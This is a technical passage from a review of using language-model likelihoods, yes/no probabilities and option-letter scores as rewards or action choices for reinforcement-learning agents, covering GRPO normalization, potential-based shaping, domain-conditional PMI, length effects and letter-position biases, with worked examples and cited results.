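Taking the logarithm of a probability never changes the order of two scores. For a single choice with certain outcomes, P(Yes) and log P(Yes) therefore favour the same action. They can disagree when the agent adds up rewards over several steps or when the outcome depends on chance:

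| Option | Scores | Total or average probability | Total or average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven route | 0.9, then 0.2 | 1.1 | −1.71 |
| Even route | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.39 |
| Gamble | 0.9 or 0.1, equally likely | 0.5 | −1.20 |
| Certain outcome | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

An agent rewarded with probabilities prefers the uneven route and the gamble, while one rewarded with log-probabilities prefers the even route and the certain outcome. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a single low-probability step greatly lowers the total. That is appropriate if each score is the chance of completing a step without ruining the task, but not if each score measures a separate benefit.

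Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which changes to a reward are safe for which purposes. If an agent chooses between gambles over whole episodes, the only changes to the return that preserve all its choices are multiplying by a positive factor and adding a constant. A score that ranks every episode correctly may therefore not lead to the right choices when outcomes depend on chance.

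Noisy comparisons can contain more information than perfect ones. If the judge's choices follow a softmax over returns, the log-odds of preferring one episode over another are proportional to the difference in their returns. This is another reason to keep graded preferences, though the argument depends on the judge's errors having that exact form.

The reward formula also determines whether temperature scaling can change the best policy. For a yes/no question, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, so the best policy stays the same if the log-odds are the agent's entire reward. If the reward is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), scaling changes the gaps between rewards unevenly, so the best policy may change.

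### Group normalization amplifies small differences

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when its advantage, a measure of how much better it did than expected, is positive. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language-model agents, estimates the advantage by comparing several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

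Three attempts with scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.0163, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a standard deviation of 0.327 and the same advantages. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives −1, 0 and 1 for both groups.) GRPO's advantages therefore stay the same if the judge raises every score in the group by the same amount or evenly compresses the scores into a narrow range. A constant added at every step still does harm, because longer attempts accumulate more of it.

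The drawback is that a gap of 0.02 may be only noise, for example from a slightly different description of the kitchen, yet it changes the policy as much as a gap of 0.4. Rounded grades have a similar problem. If seven attempts get a 7 and one gets an 8, a formula in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives advantages of −0.35 for each 7 and 2.47 for the 8, the same values as for seven failures and one success. If all eight get a 7, the standard deviation is zero, and *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that groups of identical rewards give no useful advantage. Written scores often tie, so they are prone to both problems.

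One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this division distinguishes GRPO from its variant Dr. GRPO. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without the division. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing it improved the quality and variety of texts when rewards were dense and noisy, but had little effect when they were sparse and noise-free. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that is 0.3, the advantages for scores of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.84 shrink to about −0.07, 0 and 0.07.

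### Potential-based shaping

Shaping rewards can lead an agent astray even without group normalization. In a 1998 experiment recounted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this by giving each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is:

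F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted shaping rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If Φ(s_N) is 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends on where the episode starts, not on what the agent does, so every policy's expected return from that start falls by the same amount. The ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same.

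In the tea task, let γ be 0.9 and let the potentials be 0.2 at the start, 0.5 with the kettle full, 0.8 with the water boiling and 0 at the end. The shaping rewards are 0.25, 0.22 and −0.80. After discounting, they add up to 0.25 + 0.198 − 0.648 = −0.2, which matches the formula. The negative reward at the last step more than cancels the positive rewards the robot gets earlier.

The proof relies on several conditions:

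- The potential depends on the state, not on the action or the agent's current policy.
- The potential is zero wherever an episode stops.
- The shaping reward uses the same γ as the agent's return.
- If γ is 1, every episode must eventually end.

The second condition is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent prefers the state with no reward whenever 1,000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, which is true for any γ above about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero removes the problem. The potential must also be zero at a state where a time limit ends the episode, even if that state keeps its normal potential in other episodes.

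Under these conditions, a language model's score can serve as the potential, and its errors cannot change which policy is best, though they can still slow learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping causes the same updates as using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value. Experience can correct a bad estimate, but this takes time. The ideal potential is the expected return under the best policy, so a well-calibrated answer to "Will the robot go on to serve the tea?" is a natural candidate. The question must be about the state of the kitchen, not a proposed action.

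The guarantee applies to returns, and group normalization can undermine it. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks with a reward of 10 for success. A small extra reward, totalling at most 0.1 per episode, tracked changes in how well the agent predicted its next observation. When every attempt in a group failed, this extra reward could be the main difference between them. Its weight then appeared in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancelled out. The software also normalized the rewards of individual steps, so the small episode total did not limit the extra reward's effect. Agents trained with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 ended with success rates of 0% or 1%.

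Subtracting only the mean brought success to 51.6%. Without the extra reward, the same method reached 52.6% and ordinary GRPO reached 49.5%. Under full normalization, replacing the prediction scores with random potentials gave 23.4%. Wang's extra reward depended on the agent's own predictions, which breaks the first condition, but the cancellation applies to any small shaping reward. A low β therefore does not protect against a noisy judge when most attempts fail.

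### Inconsistent rankings and uninformative rewards

A different way to limit the damage is to make the reward small when the judge is unsure. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models*, asks a language model which of two consecutive states is closer to the goal, several times for each pair. A second model then learns a score σ for every state, under the assumption that the probability of ranking state b above state a is 1 / (1 + exp(−(σ(b) − σ(a)))). If b wins a share c of the answers, the training loss for that pair is lowest when:

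σ(b) − σ(a) = log(c / (1 − c))

The difference between the scores of a and b is 2.20 if b wins 90% of the time, 0.41 if it wins 60% and 0 if it wins half. Lin uses this difference as the reward for moving from a to b, so inconsistent rankings give a reward near zero. If the score itself were the reward, two states with equal scores could both earn a large reward. In a grid world where Lin made the rankings inconsistent in only one area, the scores in other areas still rose towards the goal.

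This protects only against inconsistency. A judge that makes the same mistake every time still produces a large, wrong reward. Lin simulated rankings that were right only 60% of the time, with random errors, and ten rankings per pair were enough for almost optimal training because the errors averaged out. Repeating the rankings does not remove an error that occurs in all of them. With one ranking per pair, no method learned the two locked-door tasks from the rankings of Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, which were right for between 54% and 65% of pairs.

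Lin's reward also differs from the shaping Ng and colleagues describe, because it omits γ and replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it. Without discounting, the rewards add up to σ(s_N) − σ(s₀), so the agent learns to reach whichever final state has the highest score, and an error in that score can change the best policy. Setting the final score to zero would not help, since every policy would then have the same return. The sum also gives no incentive to finish quickly, so Lin still needed a step penalty or a discount. Performance was less sensitive to its size than when the scores themselves were the rewards.

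### What each use requires

| Use of the score | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best action in each state | The ranking within a state |
| Potential for shaping | Comparability across states, mainly for faster learning |
| Reward added at every step | Comparability across states, including the zero point and the spacing |
| Group-normalized reward | Differences between attempts that exceed the noise |
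| Estimate of success for weighing risks and costs | True probabilities |

Accurate probabilities matter when the agent has to weigh the score against something else. Suppose the robot can ask a person for help, which guarantees the tea but lowers the return from 1 to 0.7. If the judge gives working alone an 80% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, the robot works alone and gets 0.2 less on average than if it had asked for help. This can happen even if the judge correctly ranks all the ways of working alone. The SWE-RM training runs on software tasks suggest that a good ranking is also not always enough for training.

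Option-letter scores are comparable only within one list of options. An agent that adds them up across steps will seek out situations with short lists or only one sensible action, even though a situation with two sensible actions is no worse.

A theorem by Knox and colleagues gives a way to avoid this. If the highest reward in every state is 0, the best policy is to always choose an action with reward 0. Subtracting the top letter's score from every score in a list meets this condition, so only the ranking within each list matters. The agent then copies the judge's first choice everywhere, including where the judge is wrong. Knox and colleagues advise against this kind of shift in practice, because it can change the best policy if the scores were already real rewards.

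## Competing wordings and length: controlled tests of sequence likelihood

The likelihood of an action's wording depends partly on how useful the action seems in context. It also depends on how many other ways there are to express the same idea and on how many tokens the wording has, and these two factors distort comparisons between actions. Researchers have measured the distortions mostly on multiple-choice questions, because these have known answers.

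### How wordings compete for probability

Holtzman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. It asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". People choose "whirlpool bath", the only option that makes sense. But a language model assigns probability to every possible string, including "bathtub", a much more common answer that isn't on the list. The probability assigned to "bathtub" leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so a worse option with a common name can receive a higher probability.

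Rewording an answer without changing its meaning can change which answer a language model ranks first. For the question of which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" among the candidate answers, "Canada" ranks first.

The probability of a wording is the product of two factors:

P(wording | prompt) = P(idea | prompt) × P(wording | idea, prompt)

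Suppose a model gives the idea of a bath a probability of 0.60 and the idea of a puddle 0.02. If it words the first idea as "whirlpool bath" 1% of the time, that phrase has a probability of 0.006. If it words the second as "puddle" half the time, that word has a probability of 0.01, so "puddle" scores higher even though its idea is 30 times less likely. The effect is largest for ideas with many common paraphrases. "Switch on the electric kettle" shares its idea's probability with "put the kettle on", "turn on the kettle" and many other phrases, while "open the fridge" has few alternatives.

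### Domain-conditional PMI

The correction that Holtzman and colleagues propose starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more likely an answer y becomes after a prompt x:

PMI(x, y) = log (P(y | x) / P(y))

The joint probability of x and y equals both P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y). Dividing both expressions by P(x) × P(y) gives:

P(y | x) / P(y) = P(x | y) / P(x)

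Since P(x) is the same for every option, ranking by PMI gives the same order as ranking by P(x | y), the probability of the question given the answer. The options then no longer compete for probability, because the string being scored is always the question.

The difficulty is P(y), the probability of the answer with no prompt at all. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn to estimate this for isolated fragments of text, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the estimates varied wildly. They therefore use the answer's probability after a short neutral prompt from the same task, usually the last few words of the real prompt. For CommonsenseQA this is "? the answer is:". The result is domain-conditional PMI:

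score = log P(y | x) − log P(y | neutral prompt)

If "whirlpool bath" accounts for 1% of the probability of naming a bath after both prompts, the 1% cancels in the ratio. Suppose the probability of naming a bath in any wording is 0.60 after the question and 0.01 after the neutral prompt. "Whirlpool bath" and "bathtub" then both score log 60, however common each name is. The cancellation is only approximate if the question affects the choice of words, for example by mentioning a spa.

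For the tea task, a neutral prompt could be "The robot's next action is:", with no task and no description of the kitchen. With hypothetical neutral probabilities, the scores are:

| Action | Probability after the tea prompt | Probability after the neutral prompt | Ratio | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boil water | 0.100 | 0.020 | 5.0 | 1.61 |
| open the fridge | 0.048 | 0.040 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
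| switch on the electric kettle | 0.0097 | 0.0006 | 16.2 | 2.79 |

The plain product and the length-normalized likelihood rank these actions in opposite orders, but both put opening the fridge in the middle. Domain-conditional PMI puts it last because the tea task barely raises its probability.

This result is sensitive to the neutral probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare wordings. If the kettle wording had a neutral probability of 0.003, its ratio would be 3.2 and "boil water" would come first. A useless action with a rare name can also score very high. If mentioning a kettle raises the probability of "polish the electric kettle" from 0.000001 to 0.00004, its ratio is 40, higher than any in the table.

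The neutral probability depends only on the wording, so an agent with a fixed list of actions needs one extra calculation per action, before training starts. For the same reason, the correction changes comparisons between different actions but not between the same action's scores in different states.

### Results on questions with known answers

Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters on 16 splits of 13 datasets. The main tests used no fine-tuning and no worked examples in the prompt. For the largest GPT-3, the percentages of correct answers on seven of the splits were:

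| Dataset | Neutral prompt only | Raw likelihood | Length-normalized | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| RACE-M (school reading tests) | 22.5 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 55.7 |
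| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |

Domain-conditional PMI was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 splits, compared with three for length normalization and two for raw likelihood. So it was the best choice for a new dataset, but a poor one for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy.

The neutral-prompt column helps explain the difference. It shows how often the right answer was the most probable option before the model saw the question. On OpenBookQA this was 10.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so common wordings tended to be wrong and dividing by their neutral probability helped. On HellaSwag, which also has four options, it was 43.5%, so the division removed useful evidence. Holtzman and colleagues explain that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are on topic but strange in themselves, and that ARC-Easy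 contains many stock answers that are likely in any context.

If every action on an agent's list is sensible, the list probably resembles OpenBookQA more than HellaSwag, because an action's usefulness then has little to do with how common its name is. If the list includes nonsense such as "pour the fridge", the neutral probability is useful evidence, and dividing by it can make the scores worse.

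The choice of prompt can affect accuracy more than the correction does. Across 15 prompts on a dataset of film reviews, domain-conditional PMI raised the largest model's average accuracy from 72.5% to 74.8%, while the standard deviation between prompts was about 15 percentage points.

### A test that keeps the wording fixed

To check whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues rearranged the questions in COPA. One question asks for the more likely continuation of "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the rearranged version, the model receives "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and each option's score is the probability of "the bar closed". Because the same string is scored for both options, neither loses probability to its own paraphrases.

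In the original version, the raw likelihood favoured the wrong answer, "it was crowded". Both the rearranged version and domain-conditional PMI favoured "it was 3 AM". The researchers then changed the time to 3:30 AM. In the original version, the answer's log-probability fell from about −16 to about −20, making it roughly 55 times less likely, though its meaning barely changed. In the rearranged version, the log-probability stayed at about −12.

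The totals are less clear. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason why the raw likelihood does worse than domain-conditional PMI. If so, the raw likelihood should become more accurate when the questions are rearranged to remove competition. Its accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the largest, where it went from 85.2% to 83.6%. The rearranged questions are phrased less naturally, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this phrasing as the reason domain-conditional PMI did better on the original version. The rearrangement also removes differences in length, so the test cannot separate the effect of competition from that of length.

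### When competition can change the answer

A more direct measure comes from Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They define surface-form competition as the probability that goes to unlisted synonyms of the options:

competition = sum over all options of (P(all wordings of the option) − P(the listed wording))

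Nobody can list every synonym, so this is rarely possible to calculate. But the synonyms cannot have more probability than the options leave over. If M is the total probability of the listed options, competition is at most 1 − M. It therefore cannot change the top answer if:

1 − M < P(top option) − P(second option)

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that idea would reach only 0.45. In the tea example, the probability left after the three wordings is 0.842, far more than the gap of 0.052 between "boil water" and "open the fridge", so competition between wordings could have decided the ranking. This does not prove that it did, since much of the remainder may belong to unrelated replies.

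The easiest way to raise M is to list the options in the prompt. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, listing the options without the question raised M from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised M by only another 3 percentage points but raised accuracy by 12. The list mainly affects which strings the model produces, and the question affects which idea it gives the most probability. When the prompt included two worked examples and the list of options, competition between wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests.

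Higher M did not always bring higher accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, with three prompt formats and up to eight worked examples. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy rose with M, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 1.00. For OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which were trained only to predict the next token, accuracy tended to fall as M rose, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.91. A list of options followed by a request for an answer may resemble these models' training text less than a plain question does.

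Domain-conditional PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but it usually reduced the accuracy of the two strongest models when the prompt did. For models trained only on next-token prediction, Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and applying a correction. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend labelling the options with letters and scoring the letters without a correction. The models tested are old, but most models people would now use as judges are instruction-tuned, so the second recommendation usually applies.

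They also point out that PMI introduces a new form of competition. An answer that fits many questions has a high neutral probability, so PMI gives it a low score even when it is right. For a robot, "open the fridge" might be the correct step in dozens of recipes, and domain-conditional PMI would penalize it in all of them.

### Long names and predictable endings

Length would distort the scores even if every idea had only one wording. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) notes that the raw log-likelihood can favour short options. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, encountered this problem with TWOSOME, a system that uses likelihoods to choose actions rather than as rewards. TWOSOME converts the likelihoods of the available action names into action probabilities, then trains the language model, LLaMA-7B, on rewards from the environment.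 In a simulated kitchen, "pick up the tomato" could be the best action but have a lower likelihood than "serve the dish" because its name has more tokens.

Averaging over tokens overcorrects for length. LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". Tan and colleagues found that "ch" usually had a probability of up to 20%, depending on the situation, but that "op" followed it with a probability of 90% to 99%. If these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95, the word has a probability of 0.095, but the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.31. A one-token verb with a probability of 0.25 would score lower, although it is 2.6 times as likely as "chop".

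TWOSOME divides the total log-probability by the number of words. The paper compares this word normalization with token normalization and no normalization on two cooking tasks and two household tasks, with three training runs for each. Word normalization learned the best policy in all four tasks. Without normalization, the agent learned quickly at first in three tasks, but its performance then dropped sharply. Token normalization reduced this instability but slowed learning in the two cooking tasks. A fixed judge that supplies rewards would have less chance to recover from such errors than TWOSOME, whose training updates the scores.

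Word normalization does not help with predictable words. In the tea example every word is a single token, so dividing by words gives the same result as dividing by tokens. "Kettle" is still easy to predict after "electric", and "open the fridge" still ranks above "boil water". Dividing by the number of characters, another common method, gives the same order, with −0.23 for "boil water", −0.20 for "open the fridge" and −0.16 for the kettle.

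Length normalization can work well despite this, as it did on HellaSwag. Holtzman and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that models may give slightly too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, which lowers the scores of long answers most. The other is that the tokens in a typical vocabulary are about equally common, so the number of tokens is a rough guide to how unlikely an answer is after a neutral prompt. Normalizing for length would then have a similar effect to domain-conditional PMI.

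Giving all options the same length avoids the problem. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this with answers such as "16-bit", which all have the same format and number of tokens, though it still compares them by summed log-likelihood. But Tan and colleagues warn that forcing action names to similar lengths makes them difficult and sometimes impossible to write.

Recent evaluations still use different corrections for different datasets. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) divides by characters for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, MMLU and two other datasets, and uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. This largely follows the pattern in the results for GPT-3, although the raw likelihood was best there on ARC-Easy. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) combines the methods in one formula:

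score = (1 − λ) × PMI + λ × log P(answer | context) + α × length

It searches for the best λ and α for each language and task, which requires questions with known answers. To do the same for an agent, a designer needs some actions with known outcomes.

### Names, articles and repeated nouns

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system that also uses likelihoods to choose actions and not as rewards. SayCan controls a robot in an office kitchen. It multiplies the likelihood of each skill's name by an estimate of the robot's chance of carrying out that skill, and the robot uses the skill with the highest product. "Pick up the apple" may be a very likely next step after a request for fruit, but its product is low if no apple is in view.

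Small changes to an action's name can affect its likelihood. Ahn and colleagues found that misspellings or confusing "a" with "an" could cause problems, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Tan and colleagues report that "tomato" becomes extremely unlikely if the name omits the article, as in "pick up tomato". The best name can also change with the situation. When their agent is holding a bowl, "put the tomato in the plate" is more likely than "pick up the tomato", although both names stand for the same action.

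Words that appear in the prompt become more likely in the answer. Ahn and colleagues warn that a prompt whose examples are all about apples distorts the scores for apples. Tan and colleagues use this effect deliberately, mentioning an object several times to encourage actions that involve it. In a reward, the effect would cause errors, since a description that mentions the tomato three times would raise the reward for picking it up. Domain-conditional PMI does not remove this error if the neutral prompt doesn't mention the tomato.

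A short option does not always have the advantage, because fitting the expected format can matter more than length. SayCan's plans end with the one-word option "done", but the model was unlikely to choose it when the prompt contained no example plans, even though its length should have helped. Only 10% of plans were then correct, compared with about half when they did not have to end with "done". With 17 examples, 88% were correct with or without that requirement.

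### Counting ideas instead of wordings

Another way to avoid competition between wordings is to let the model answer freely and match each reply to the closest action on the list. "Put the kettle on" then counts towards "switch on the electric kettle". If 12 of 20 replies match that action, its score is 0.6, with no need for token probabilities. This method requires generating many more replies, and the matching step can make mistakes.

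Ahn and colleagues tested a simpler version, which matched each step of a written plan to the most similar skill. Over 101 instructions, 74% of its plans were correct, compared with 67% when the robot chose the skills whose names had the highest likelihood. They describe the two results as similar. Adding estimates of the robot's chance of success in the kitchen to the likelihoods raised the 67% to 84%, a larger difference than the one between the two ways of using the language model.

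Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) report a larger difference in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*. They used Qwen1.5-7B to propose actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model completed 19% of the tasks when they matched its free replies to actions and none when they used the likelihoods of the action names.

Their formula may explain much of this gap. It applies the softmax to the probabilities, whereas the usual method applies it to their logarithms. The exponential of any small number is close to 1, so all the actions get almost equal chances. For the three tea actions, the formula gives 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, while dividing each probability by the total gives 0.63, 0.30 and 0.06. An agent that follows the formula would choose almost at random, so the failure is weak evidence about likelihood as a measure.

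### Competition between verdict tokens

The yes/no score has a milder form of the same problem, because "Yes", "yes" and "True" can split the probability of approval. Software can add up the probabilities of these variants, but it can't do so for every possible wording of an action. Most verdict words are also single tokens, so length doesn't affect their scores.

Let a be the share of all affirmative probability that belongs to "Yes", and b the share of all negative probability that belongs to "No". Then:

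P("Yes") / P("No") = (a / b) × (total affirmative / total negative)

Suppose the affirmative variants have a total probability of 0.60 and the negative ones 0.30, so the correct ratio score is 0.67. If "Yes" has only half of the affirmative total and "No" has all of the negative total, each token has a probability of 0.30, and the score from these two tokens alone falls to 0.50.

If a/b is the same for every action, the error shifts all the log-odds equally, so the ranking stays the same but the scores are less well calibrated. If a/b varies, for example because some prompts contain a statement that makes "True" a more natural answer, the ranking can change too. Adding up the variants' probabilities removes both errors, except for any error due to variants missing from the list.

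The condition from Wiegreffe and colleagues also applies here, but it guarantees only the verdict, not the score, which matters when an agent's reward is the score itself. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "No" 0.20, the remaining 0.10 cannot change the verdict. The ratio score is 0.78, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.70, if the remainder is all negative, to 0.80, if it is all affirmative.

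A neutral prompt can correct a judge that favours one verdict regardless of the question. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Holtzman and colleagues also recorded which verdict each model favoured after a neutral prompt. Always giving that verdict was right 62.2% of the time for two sizes of GPT-3 and 37.8% for the other two, so the two pairs favoured opposite verdicts. If all actions share one neutral prompt, the correction subtracts the same number from every action's log-odds, so it can improve calibration but cannot change the ranking of actions or the AUC.

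### Why trained likelihood rewards depend on exact tokens

Competition between wordings also affects models that researchers train to give rewards. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of getting a reward from the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a small component that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a number. An implicit reward model uses the likelihood of the response:

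reward = β × log (P(response | prompt) / P_ref(response | prompt))

P_ref is usually the probability from the model before training, and β is a constant. The formula resembles PMI, but it compares the probabilities from two models given the same prompt, whereas PMI compares one model's probabilities under two prompts. Both kinds of reward model learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better.

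Razin and colleagues analysed how one training step changes the reward for a response outside the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed the model's internal representations stay fixed. How an explicit reward changes depends on whether the new response's representation is more similar to that of the better or the worse response in the training pair. Paraphrases tend to have similar representations, so their rewards usually rise together. How an implicit reward changes also depends on whether the responses share tokens, and the reward can move in the wrong direction if they don't.

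In the tea task, for example, training that rewards "fill the kettle" makes "fill" more likely as the first word. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so other words become less likely, including "put", which begins "put water in the kettle". That paraphrase can therefore receive a lower reward even though it describes the same action.

Razin and colleagues produced an extreme form of this failure in a controlled experiment. They trained four small models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both the explicit and the implicit reward models were perfectly accurate on the original responses. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so training had reversed their preference on the new wordings.

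The effect was smaller with realistic data. The researchers trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on preferences between chatbot responses. The explicit reward models were 75% accurate on new responses of the same kind and 67% accurate on paraphrases and translations, compared with 65% and 60% for the implicit ones. The implicit models did better on mathematics and programming, which were new subjects for these models, at 72% compared with 62%, so their weakness is specific to changes of wording.

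An implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, and are much easier to check than to find. The model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99% accuracy but could not generate a single correct one. This result counts against a possible alternative explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them.

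They also tested a reward model that receives the response in its prompt, answers whether the response is good, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Their main conclusions about explicit reward models held for this version too. Two paraphrases of an action can both get a high probability of "Yes" because each is judged in its own prompt, whereas two continuations of a single prompt have to divide the probability between them.

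## Option letters: controlled tests of position, label and format effects

If the prompt lists the robot's actions as A, B and C, the scored text is a single letter, however long or unusual the action's name is. The scores need no correction for length, and "switch on the electric kettle" no longer loses probability to another wording of the same action, such as "put the kettle on". But the model has to connect each letter with the right action, and it may favour some letters or positions regardless of the actions.

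### What letters remove from the score

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared option letters with the likelihood of each answer's wording on 20 datasets. They used Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on code. They gave the likelihood method an advantage by reporting the best of its three variants on each dataset (raw, length-normalized, and divided by the probability after a neutral prompt). With worked examples in the prompt, letters were still more accurate by 9.7 percentage points on average. The likelihood method did better on four datasets. Three of these have mostly short answers, so wording and length matter less, and the fourth has some unusually long answers, which may be harder to connect with a letter.

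One experiment tested the effect of wording directly by randomly changing letters in the answers to upper or lower case. The answers kept their meaning but became very improbable as text. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 49.6% with the best likelihood variant, but only from 82.4% to 79.8% with option letters.

Scoring by letter also takes less computation, because one call to the model scores the whole list, whereas scoring by likelihood needs a calculation for every option. The model sees all the options together, so it can compare them before it answers.

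### Connecting each letter with its option

Symbol binding is Robinson and colleagues' term for the ability to connect options with their labels. A model without it can recognize the best option and still give the wrong letter. When GPT-3 was given the options pizza, a lollipop and French beans, in that order, it gave A the highest probability. With the order reversed it still chose A, so its answer changed from pizza to French beans.

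To measure symbol binding, they present each question with its options in every possible order, which gives 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model picks its most common answer, averaged over all questions. With four options, a model that always picks the letter A scores 25%, and one whose answer never depends on the order scores 100%, even if the answer is wrong. On 100 OpenBookQA questions, Codex and the largest InstructGPT model (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions) scored far higher than the original GPT-3, and GPT-2 scored close to 25%.

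This ability determined whether letters helped. On OpenBookQA, switching from the best likelihood variant to letters lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 57.4% to 41.4% but raised InstructGPT's from 58.4% to 77.4%.

Most later models, even small ones, can match an answer to its option letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated this ability in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All their models could name the colour without a list of options, so any mistake with the list came from the format. Many models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo families were perfect or nearly so, and most could also use numbers or the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X. When two of the models were given the unusual labels, their early layers still favoured A, B, C and D, and only late layers switched to the letters in the prompt.

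Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined when a model settles on an answer's letter. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the winning option from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. A probe could identify the winner immediately after the last option. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, this probe still found the winning option's place in the list but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards, so they could choose the right option and still give the wrong letter.

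### Preferences for letters and positions

The standard test of such preferences is to move the right answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models on three sets of questions. On the MMLU exam questions, the percentages of correct answers for four of the models were:

| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
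|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

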